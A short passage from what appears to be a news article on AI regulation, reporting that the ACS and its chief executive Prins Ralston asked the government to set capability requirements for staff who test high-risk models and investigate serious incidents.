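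The ACS responded by asking the government to set clear capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked its chief executive, Prins Ralston. The question is reasonable, because a regulator cannot enforce a safety rule if none of its staff can tell whether a company has broken it.
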